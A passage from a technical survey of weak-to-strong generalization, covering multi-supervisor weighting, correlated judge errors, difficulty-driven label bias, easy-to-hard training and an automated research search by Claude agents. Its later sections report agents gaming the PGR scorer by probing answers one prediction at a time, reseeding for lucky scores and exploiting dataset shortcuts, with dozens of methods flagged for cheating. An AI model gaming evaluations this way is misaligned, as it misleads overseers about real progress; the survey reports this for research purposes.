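*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) presents RAVEN, a method that learns how much to trust each supervisor while it trains the student. It is designed for supervisors that label unfamiliar data, such as a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. Naive fine-tuning often fails on such data. In tests on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and frost, the naively fine-tuned student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

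The student trains on a weighted average of the supervisors' answers, and the weights θ add up to 1. Because cross-entropy is linear in its label, the loss equals

Σ θᵢCᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the student's cross-entropy against supervisor i alone. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. Keep the weights equal and train the student only on examples where all the supervisors agree.
2. Train on all the examples, alternately updating the student and the weights to lower the loss.

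In the second stage, the method gives more weight to the supervisor whose labels the student already predicts best. This helps only if the student agrees most with the most accurate supervisor. Suppose A and B give the same wrong answers on 20% of questions, and C is wrong on a different 10%. A student that has learned the majority's answers matches A and B every time and C only 70% of the time, so weight moves away from C, the best supervisor. A student that has learned the truth from the questions where all three agree matches C 90% of the time and the others 80%, so weight moves toward C. In explaining why the method works, Jeon and colleagues assume that the supervisors' combined answer resembles the best supervisor's.

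The table shows results with three supervisors. The image row averages results on three datasets: wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue scans from new hospitals and satellite pictures from other years. In the review tasks, the model predicts ratings given by new customers. In the last two rows, the score is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's replies after training to those from before training.

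| Task | Supervisor → ceiling | Naive PGR | Equal weights PGR | RAVEN PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 45.6 → 81.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Reviews, Llama 8B | 68.2 → 72.2 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Reviews, Qwen 7B | 66.3 → 70.8 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Reviews, Qwen 14B | 66.3 → 75.7 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Medical exams, Meditron 70B | 25.7 → 36.4 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Harmless replies | 59.8 → 67.0 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
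| Human-like replies | 57.5 → 83.0 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Jeon and colleagues report a relative improvement in PGR of more than 30% over the best alternative on shifted tasks. On images, for example, the 55% improvement corresponds to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and most of the gap to the ceiling remained. The largest PGRs come from the review tasks with a gap of only about four points.

The confidence loss, another baseline, reached a PGR of only 0.03 on the shifted images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it reached 0.68 and RAVEN reached 0.66, so learned weights seem to matter mainly when the supervisors are labeling shifted images.

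By the end of training, RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the supervisor that was most accurate on the test data, even though the student never saw a correct label. Surprisingly, the exceptions were runs where the supervisors' accuracies differed more. RAVEN also did about as well as training on the best supervisor alone (52.0% against 51.7% on images), and in practice a developer couldn't tell which supervisor was best.

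The supervisors in the main experiments were copies of one model trained with different random seeds, so many of their differences were closer to noise than to the consistent habits of different people. RAVEN still did best when the supervisors had different architectures or training data, but its PGR on images was only about 0.10. It also gives each supervisor one weight for all questions, so it can't favor one supervisor on law and another on medicine. A version with separate weights for each example did worse, perhaps because it was harder to train.

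### When the student inherits a supervisor's bias

A supervisor's errors also depend on the data it learned from, and the student may be trained on a different mix of data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies this for a single supervisor. Most images in Waterbirds, one of its datasets, show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. The minority group, with the backgrounds switched, makes up 5% of the training set.

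In the study's linear model, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor if the minority share is the same in both models' training data. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. Suppose the supervisor's training data has a 40% minority share, the student's has 10%, and the test data is balanced. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the part of the error due to the background is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the supervisor and (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for the student. The student's is nine times as large, which can outweigh what it gains by filtering out noise.

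Balancing the student's data can therefore reduce how much the student gains. In experiments on four image datasets, increasing the minority share of the student's data helped when the supervisor had learned from balanced data. When the supervisor had learned from biased data, the gain was positive with equally biased student data and fell as the student's data became more balanced. A developer with several supervisors might do best to have each one label data like the data it learned from, although the study didn't test this.

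The study's remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident. The retraining replaces cross-entropy with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. This loss penalizes confident disagreement with the weak label less than cross-entropy does. With q = 0.7, a student that gives the label a probability of 1% has a loss of 1.4, versus 4.6 under cross-entropy.

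Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and group shares. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the datasets, and accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds improved by 21%. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, part of the benefit came from dropping minority examples, which brought the mix of groups in the student's data closer to the supervisor's. The method doesn't require group labels. However, a student that is confident in a shared mistake would keep making it.

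### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

A less accurate supervisor can be the better one to learn from, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Li and Cai extend this result to several supervisors, for squared error and a linear student. Suppose two supervisors have uncorrelated errors. Supervisor A has an error of 5, of which the student would inherit 1, and supervisor B has an error of 3, all of which the student would inherit. The student would learn better from A, although B is more accurate.

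| Training labels | Labels' own error | Error the student inherits |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A alone | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 37.5% A, 62.5% B (most accurate labels) | 1.88 | 1.31 |
| 75% A, 25% B (best for the student) | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Weighting the supervisors to make their combined labels as accurate as possible leaves the student with almost twice as much inherited error as the best weights. Li and Cai prove that the error can be arbitrarily many times larger. In a simulated set of supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai do not establish how often ranking supervisors by accuracy differs in practice from ranking them by value to the student.

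Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. If you add any function h to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same. The weights used to combine the labels add up to 1, so even perfect weights leave a mistake that every supervisor makes at full strength.

A few correct labels can be enough to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors and n correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. Five supervisors and 400 correct labels give 4/400, or 1% of the labels' mean square. But if the correct labels never cover a rare kind of question, they can't be used to determine which supervisor to trust on it.

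### Keeping only the labels that supervisors agree on

A simpler way to use several supervisors is to discard the labels they disagree on. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that score each step of an argument about how switching off one gene affects another. The weak labels came from a language model given three different prompts and from several smaller models that tried to complete the argument from each step.

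Combining all these sources by majority vote gave an average F1 score of 68.5, compared with 66.9 for a single source. On a type of cell absent from training, the model scored about 64 whether it trained on all the labels or only on the 62% where the sources agreed on both the step itself and similar steps. Filtering by agreement therefore reduced the number of labels needed without making the model more accurate. Training on 100,000 arguments balanced between high and low agreement gave a slightly higher score than training on all 351,000 (64.5 against 64.0).

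The labeling process used the correct final answer to each question, so this isn't a pure test of weak supervision. The scores also measure final answers, so they don't show whether the sources agreed on false steps.

### How independent supervisors are

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine models that judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

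k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 2.2 for these nine. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

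*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate of a majority vote with unlimited voters. In its model, each voter errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is still wrong about 12% of the time, even with infinitely many voters.

Choosing supervisors from different developers may make their errors slightly less correlated. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which covers 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between families on estimation problems. More capable supervisors may be less independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large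 Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models' errors are more correlated.

Human supervisors could be more varied than language models, but people also share textbooks, intuitions and senses. For example, everyone who watches the SmartVault's doctored camera sees the same diamond, so they can all make the same mistake.

### Requiring students to agree

Some entrants in the ELK contest proposed training many reporters, with different data or random seeds, and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center objected that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. Producing even one would solve most of the problem, and agreement might not identify it. If 90 of 100 reporters simulate the same human observer and ten are direct translators, selecting for agreement discards the ten because they disagree with the majority wherever the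 observer is wrong.

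## When the supervisor's errors fall on the hardest questions

Even supervisors with little else in common tend to make mistakes on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. This bias is harder to deal with than one based on reply length, which a student can ignore when judging quality, because the student has to deal with whatever makes a question hard in order to answer it. If a math problem takes six steps instead of two, the supervisor is more likely to make a mistake, but the student still needs the extra steps to get the problem right.

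Language models also seem to represent difficulty in a form that fine-tuning could easily use. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tested for such a representation with linear probes on 60 model variants. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2026) found that probes on deep layers predicted difficulty accurately in the language they were trained on, while probes on shallow layers transferred better across 21 languages. If a student can work out the answers to yes-or-no questions and also represents how hard they are, it only has to reverse its answers on the hard ones to imitate a supervisor who gets those wrong.

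### Why the labels can't settle it

Suppose a supervisor labels 8,000 easy questions correctly but chooses a tempting wrong answer on 2,000 hard ones. One student answers every question correctly. Another answers the easy questions correctly but repeats the supervisor's mistakes on the hard ones. Both assign 90% probability to the answer they choose. The table shows their total cross-entropy.

| Training data | Always truthful | Truthful only on easy questions |
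|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 labels | 5,450 | 1,050 |
| The 8,000 easy labels | 840 | 840 |

With all the labels, training favors the student that repeats the supervisor's mistake. If the developer drops the hard questions, the two students fit the remaining labels equally well, and having ten times as many easy labels would not change that. Which student training produces then depends only on the prior, meaning whatever pretraining and the network's design make easier to learn. The SmartVault's two reporters are tied in the same way when people label only the simple scenes.

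The argument assumes that most labels on some recognizable group of hard questions are wrong. If most are right, the labels still push the student toward the truth, and dropping them wastes information. If the supervisor is guessing, the labels teach the student nothing about those questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) analyzes a similar case. As in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, the student learns hard patterns from items that also contain easy patterns. When such items are very rare, the student may struggle with the hard patterns and even get worse at the easy ones.

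A developer also has to know which labels to drop. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Filtering helped when the supervisor's labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%, even though the supervisor's confidence was usually a good guide to its accuracy. Confidence would be a worse guide when the supervisor is a person who feels sure of a tempting wrong answer.

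### What difficulty does to the other methods

Many of the methods in earlier sections need to separate the supervisor's errors from the task itself. In product-of-experts training, the student learns from labels that go against the bias, but the hard questions have no such labels if the supervisor always gives the tempting answer. Erasing difficulty from the activations or training with an adversarial penalty can also remove information the student needs to solve the problem, such as how many steps it takes.

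Withholding evidence doesn't work well either, because removing the hard part of a question changes the question. Training on several supervisors helps when they find different questions hard. But when a question misleads all of them in the same way, neither group DRO nor invariant risk minimization corrects the shared mistake.

### Equal error rates, different errors

The experiment with wrong labels on the longest prompts was part of a wider test by Burns and colleagues of how much it matters where the errors fall. For each dataset, they started from correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match a small model's accuracy. They chose the labels to flip in five ways:

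- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the ceiling model was right and most confident

All six sets of labels, including the small model's own, were equally accurate, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between them. How well the confidence loss worked also depended on which labels were wrong.

The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence place errors according to what is difficult for the student, not for its supervisor. When the wrong labels fall on questions the student is unsure about, it has few strong beliefs that contradict them. When they fall on questions it finds easy, every wrong label contradicts a strong belief, but the student can also learn the simple pattern of reversing any answer that seems obvious. Human errors could resemble the second case if people struggle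 with questions that a much more capable student finds easy.

Burns and colleagues warn that random errors are very different from the errors that matter for supervising superhuman models. A method that works on randomly flipped labels may therefore fail on a person's labels, even if both sets are 80% accurate.

### Training only on easy questions

If the labels on hard questions are likely to be wrong, a developer can train on easy questions with correct labels and hope that the student also gets the hard ones right. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

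Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles from Lichess, which rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. The training puzzles were rated below a cutoff that varied from 800 to 1300. Fine-tuning improved the models' results on the test set as a whole, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, the models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. They can't have learned this weakness from a supervisor's mistakes, because the training solutions were all correct.

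On the language tasks, the researchers defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it consistently. Among training sets of the same size with only correct labels, those that included harder questions generally gave better results. Large models trained on easy questions still often did well. Results looked better when GPT-4 judged which questions were easy, and models trained on the easiest 30% generalized well. But GPT-4's ratings may have been noisy, which would have let some hard questions into the easy set.

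Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They measured the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

A model answers hard questions more accurately when it is given hard examples than when it is given none. The supervision gap recovered (SGR) is the share of that gain that easy examples achieve. With eight or ten easy solved examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70B had an SGR between 70% and 100% on science questions, trivia and school math. Light fine-tuning gave similar results on most of the tasks. But in the chess experiment, the SGR on the hardest puzzles would have been about zero.

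Hase and colleagues also tested hard questions that were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. In science, training on high-school labels gave better results on college questions than training on college labels once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college ones were wrong. Such error rates are realistic, since experts can get up to 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong. The benefit was smaller when the gap in difficulty was wider. The SGR on college science was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

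Their explanation is that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They also note that their results may not carry over to questions that almost no amount of human effort can settle.

### Difficult for whom?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

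P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model whose ability is 2 points above a question's difficulty answers it correctly 88% of the time, and one 2 points below does so 12% of the time. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was best between neighboring groups and shrank as the gap grew, eventually leaving some models worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, models trained on the easiest group quickly got worse at questions from about the middle of the difficulty range upward. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any group barely helped with the others.

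Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, which correlated only weakly with difficulty for the language models. Many questions that are hard for people are therefore easy for models. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less knowledge left for easy examples to bring out. Some of their groups had only about 100 questions, and training on so few for five passes could harm a model regardless of the questions' difficulty.

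A human supervisor's labels go wrong on the questions people find hard. If what people find hard has little to do with what the student finds hard, the student may already be able to answer many of the questions people mislabel. The link between the two students then matters more, because a student that could answer correctly might still repeat the human mistake.

The training method also affects how well a model handles tasks more complex than those it trained on. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler planning-type tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the complex tasks. A form of reinforcement learning worked best, but accuracy still fell as complexity rose.

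### Judging hard solutions instead of writing them

A student trained on easy problems may be better at judging solutions to hard ones than at writing them, because one step of a hard solution may be no harder to check than one step of an easy solution. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a reward model to score each step of a solution, using only problems from levels 1 to 3, and then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from all levels.

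| Training | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions, first dataset | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the step scorer | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Easy solutions, second dataset | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the step scorer | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Solutions from all levels, second dataset | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The model trained without any solutions to hard problems did better on hard problems than the one fine-tuned on solutions from all levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. The test had roughly 260 hard problems, so the larger of the two gains on them, 2.7 points, is about seven problems.

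Using a reward model to choose among many attempts gave clearer gains. On interview-level programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model passed 14.5% of the tests with a single attempt. When a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts, the pass rate rose to 25.8%. On the harder competition problems, the pass rate rose from 4.4% to 10.0%.

### When flawed labels on hard questions are worth keeping

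Dropping the hard questions can also be a mistake. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) compared training on flawed solutions to hard math problems with training on more accurate solutions to easier subproblems taken from them. Even when 90% of the hard-problem solutions reached the wrong final answer, training on them beat training on subproblem solutions with a 10% error rate by about 11 points on MATH. On several benchmarks, it also beat training on subproblem solutions with no errors.

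A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. About 90% of the solutions from both GPT-4o-mini and Command-R were wrong, but Command-R's contained a larger share of faulty steps, and the student trained on them scored 12 points lower on MATH than the student trained on GPT-4o-mini's. It also did worse than a student trained on subproblems. A wrong yes-or-no label has no correct steps to learn from, so this result applies to written solutions but not to the weak labels in most of the experiments described so far. The wrong solutions were also ordinary language model failures, and a human misconception that runs through every step could do more harm.

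### What can break the tie

Studies of easy-to-hard generalization mostly test whether the student becomes able to answer hard questions, and rarely give it a specific wrong rule that fits all the easy labels. The experiment by Mallen and colleagues, with models that answered correctly for Alice and falsely for Bob, comes closer. A CCS probe trained on everyone's prompts recovered 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, while one trained only on Alice's easy questions recovered 54%, so leaving out the untrustworthy cases helped a lot. Even their best probe, which used labels and did better on average, recovered only 40% on science questions. Bob's errors also depended on his name rather than on difficulty, which probably made them easier to separate from the truth. Easy-to-hard probes weren't reliable in the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues either.

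The forum post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes a purer test. Developers would train a model to answer questions about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences, then see whether it also answers honestly about their tone. The post predicts that this alone would probably fail. It suggests also penalizing answers about tone that people can recognize as implausible, even if they don't know the right answer. That would leave only honest answers and convincing false ones, including the supervisor's own mistakes, which the supervisor finds plausible.

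A developer can also choose easy questions that expose a particular wrong rule. Suppose people can check short mathematical proofs but accept any long one that looks polished. Most short proofs that look polished are also correct, and most that don't are not. If the developer adds 100 short proofs that look polished but contain an error people can find, a student that judges by polish with 90% confidence has about 220 more units of loss than an equally confident truthful one. A student could still check short proofs and judge long ones by polish, but it would have to learn two rules and when to switch between them, so a prior that favors simplicity is more likely to lead to the truth.

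This doesn't work against the human simulator, which follows a single rule and is right on every question people can check.

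## Trying many methods on the same tasks

We can't rank these methods by their published results, because researchers tested them on different models, tasks and supervisors. The same method's results can also vary greatly between setups, as the confidence loss's did. Two studies compare several families of methods fairly by keeping the models and data fixed and changing only the method.

### EleutherAI's comparison

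In the earlier study, the research group EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, both small by current standards. The team used 25 language datasets, nearly all from the 2023 experiments. Every model scored almost perfectly on four of them, so only the other 21 were informative. The student beat its supervisor on all 21.

To increase the student's gains, the team then compared ordinary cross-entropy with three other losses: the confidence loss, a version of it that doesn't round the student's answer to yes or no, and one that trains only on items the student is unsure about.

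They also had the finished student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it should do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve performance.

Other experiments used simple classifiers trained to predict the weak labels from the pretrained student's activations. One was a logistic regression, and another gave each item the most common label among its 50 nearest neighbors. The team tried using the classifiers' answers directly, training the student on those answers, and dropping the 10% of weak labels that a classifier disagreed with most. All three approaches did worse overall than ordinary fine-tuning, although they sometimes beat it on individual datasets. Changing the classifiers' settings or the layer they read didn't help.

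Only the confidence loss showed a possible gain. It beat cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, the confidence loss would win 16 or more only 1.3% of the time. But tests that also use the size of each difference gave weaker evidence, with p-values of .135 for a t-test and .079 for a Wilcoxon test. The five deficits must therefore have tended to be larger than the gains. The confidence loss was also the best of several modifications, which makes a lucky result more likely.

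EleutherAI suggests that ordinary fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The team cautions that larger models may behave differently, since the confidence loss also had little effect on models of roughly this size in the 2023 experiments. A later search by Anthropic found much more room for improvement on a different task.

### A search by nine AI agents

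In that search, published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do the research. Each agent could propose methods, write code and train models, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the kind of task on which naive fine-tuning had the lowest PGR in 2023. The agents had no correct labels, but they could send a student's answers to a server, which returned the student's PGR.

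Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- eliciting the student's own answers without labels
- using reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days, which amounted to 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

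Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost triple the human result. The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93.

### A probe and a search for consistent answers

The method that scored 0.93 combines contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free probe described earlier, with an "evolution strategy", which improves a model by trying random changes to its weights.

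1. Record the student's activations for each pair of replies in both orders, and train a CCS probe on every layer. Keep the probe with the lowest loss, and treat as true whichever of its two groups agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. Compare the probe's answer with the weak label on each pair. If they agree, weight the example by the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, give it a very small weight.
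3. Fine-tune the student for one pass on examples sampled according to these weights, with each pair in both orders.
4. Make a small random change to the student's LoRA weights, then try the opposite change. Score both versions on 200 unlabeled training pairs, move the weights toward the better one, and repeat.
5. Do all of this with 16 random seeds. At test time, average each student's answers over both orders, then combine the students after removing the most extreme answers.

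The score in step 4 uses no labels. Let p be the probability that the student gives to the first reply being better, and p′ the probability it gives to whichever reply comes first after a swap. The score for a pair is

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|.

The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. The table shows the score for a pair in which the first reply is both better and longer.

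| What the student prefers | p | p′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| The longer reply | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The search therefore removes a preference for the first reply, but it would strengthen a preference for longer replies as readily as one for better replies, so it depends on the earlier steps to start the student in the right direction. Those steps use the weak labels, so a mistake that the probe and the supervisor share would remain.

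### A learned model of the supervisor's errors

The method that scored 0.78 applies the Bayesian calculation from the section on anchors. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each pair and combines the weak label with the pretrained model's own prediction.

1. Ask the frozen base model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders. Its average preference becomes the prior.
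2. Describe each pair by the supervisor's confidence, the base model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether it agrees with the weak label.
3. Fit a model that uses these features to predict how often the supervisor would choose reply A if A were better, and how often if B were better. No correct labels are available, so the fit maximizes the probability of the weak labels, averaged over the two possible answers.
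4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior, the weak label and the estimated error rates into a new label.
5. Train the student on the new labels, re-estimate the error rates using the student's predictions, and compute the labels again. Do this twice.

At test time, the developer discards the error model and uses the student alone.

Suppose the base model gives reply A a 90% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor would choose A 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better, the new label gives A a 72% chance, so it still favors A despite the supervisor's choice. If those rates are 55% and 50%, the supervisor's choice carries almost no information, and A's chance only falls to 89%.

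Like any anchor, the method keeps a misconception that the base model and the supervisor share.

### Familiar ideas in new combinations

Most parts of the two methods correspond to ideas that researchers had tested separately.

| Part | Method's PGR | Related idea |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on paired statements | 0.93 | Consistency between a statement and its negation |
| Low weight where probe and supervisor disagree | 0.93 | Dropping labels that are probably wrong |
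| Search for confident answers that survive a swap | 0.93 | Consistency penalty and confidence loss |
| Base model's opinion as a prior | 0.78 | Anchor to the pretrained belief |
| Error rates that depend on the item | 0.78 | Modeling the supervisor's mistakes |
| Error model discarded after training | 0.78 | Bias-only model in product-of-experts training |

The agents usually tested the effect of removing a part, so they had already dropped most parts that contributed nothing. This isn't evidence that any one part would work well alone.

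The other three methods mostly choose which labels to trust. One, which scored 0.75, trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels are easiest to predict from the student's activations and best match the labels of similar examples. Another, which scored 0.68, trains first on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The last, which scored 0.62, measures how much the loss on each example falls during training. If the loss barely falls, the method treats the label as probable noise and moves it toward 50%.

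The method that scored 0.75 closely resembles EleutherAI's filtering, which also used logistic regression and nearest neighbors but did not improve results. EleutherAI dropped 10% of the labels instead of half, and used different models and tasks. The agents could also adjust their filter until the score improved. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

### How far to trust the score

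The agents could submit as many sets of answers as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Keeping the best of many methods also favors those that scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.13 too high on average. That's far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily reorder methods with similar scores.

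Some agents exploited the scoring more directly. One trained models with many random seeds, kept the best scorer, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Others recovered correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

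Agents also found shortcuts in the math and coding data, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. The most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the code and worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were more reliable. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that cheated. But shortcuts in the data also worked on the harder test problems meant to check generalization, so a good score on unfamiliar problems doesn't rule out the use of shortcuts.

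For this reason, Wen and colleagues ran the main search only on chat preferences, where they found the data harder to exploit. They then applied two of the resulting methods to math and coding, changing only the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before fine-tuning, which were much less accurate for code.

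### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried the learned error model on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data showing which replies people found more helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls the learned error model the agents' most effective method, but it was the one that had scored 0.78.

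Their explanation is that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, if the base model had given reply A only 52% instead of 90%, the new label would have given it 24%, and the student would mostly have learned the supervisor's answer.

They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They asked it only to answer A or B, without letting it reason first, and they didn't compare the probabilities it assigned to the full replies. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also acknowledge that, more generally, the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used in the search.

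### A follow-up with stricter tests

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the 0.97 result. The closest follow-up is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy. The study tests whether a search of this kind can produce methods that generalize, but it doesn't test learning from a weak supervisor.

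The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and they scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve. Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. They did not use Petri scores to choose the method.

For all ten behaviors, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. This makes the earlier weak-to-strong search look riskier, since it optimized for a single dataset.

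Chen and colleagues warn that their best scores are biased upward, because each is the highest of roughly 150 scores. They also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This time the agent was optimizing for the Petri score, so the result doesn't show how well the training would do on an independent test.

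### Choosing a method without the answers

Computing PGR requires correct labels for both the student's score and the ceiling. People who supervise a model on questions they can't answer won't have those labels. The 0.97 result shows that a student trained on weak labels can nearly reach the ceiling with some training method, but the agents needed correct labels to find that method.

Selecting among methods can mislead even if it reveals very little about the answers. Choosing the best of 1,000 fixed methods reveals at most about 10 bits. That's far too little to memorize a test set, but one bit is enough to choose between a method that produces a truthful student and one that produces an imitator. The weak labels can't provide that bit if the imitator fits them equally well or better. Agents that revise their methods after each score can take in much more than 10 bits.

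Studies of label-free methods sometimes use correct answers in this way too. In their stress tests, Canavan and colleagues chose the layer for their probes by how well CCS performed on the original math problems. For the unsupervised probes, they counted whichever direction scored better as "true". A developer without the answers couldn't do either. The 0.93 method makes both choices without correct labels, but the agents decided to keep the method as a whole based on its PGR.

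Research on noisy labels has a similar problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that most studies report either the best test accuracy during training or the average over the last few passes, both of which require access to the test set. It also reports accuracy at the point in training where the model best matches held-out noisy labels, a point that a developer could find in practice.

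The choice of labels for tuning can also change which method looks best. *crowd-hpo* (2025) studied methods for learning from crowd workers' labels, and found that tuning the methods on correct labels brought large gains and changed their ranking. Rules designed for tuning with noisy labels also did much better than default settings. These rules may help less with a weak supervisor, for the same reason that held-out weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training.

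A developer could instead choose the method that works best on similar tasks with known answers, but that choice may not transfer. In the transfer tests, choosing the second method for its score of 0.75 on math would have made the student worse at judging code. Testing on several tasks should reduce this risk.

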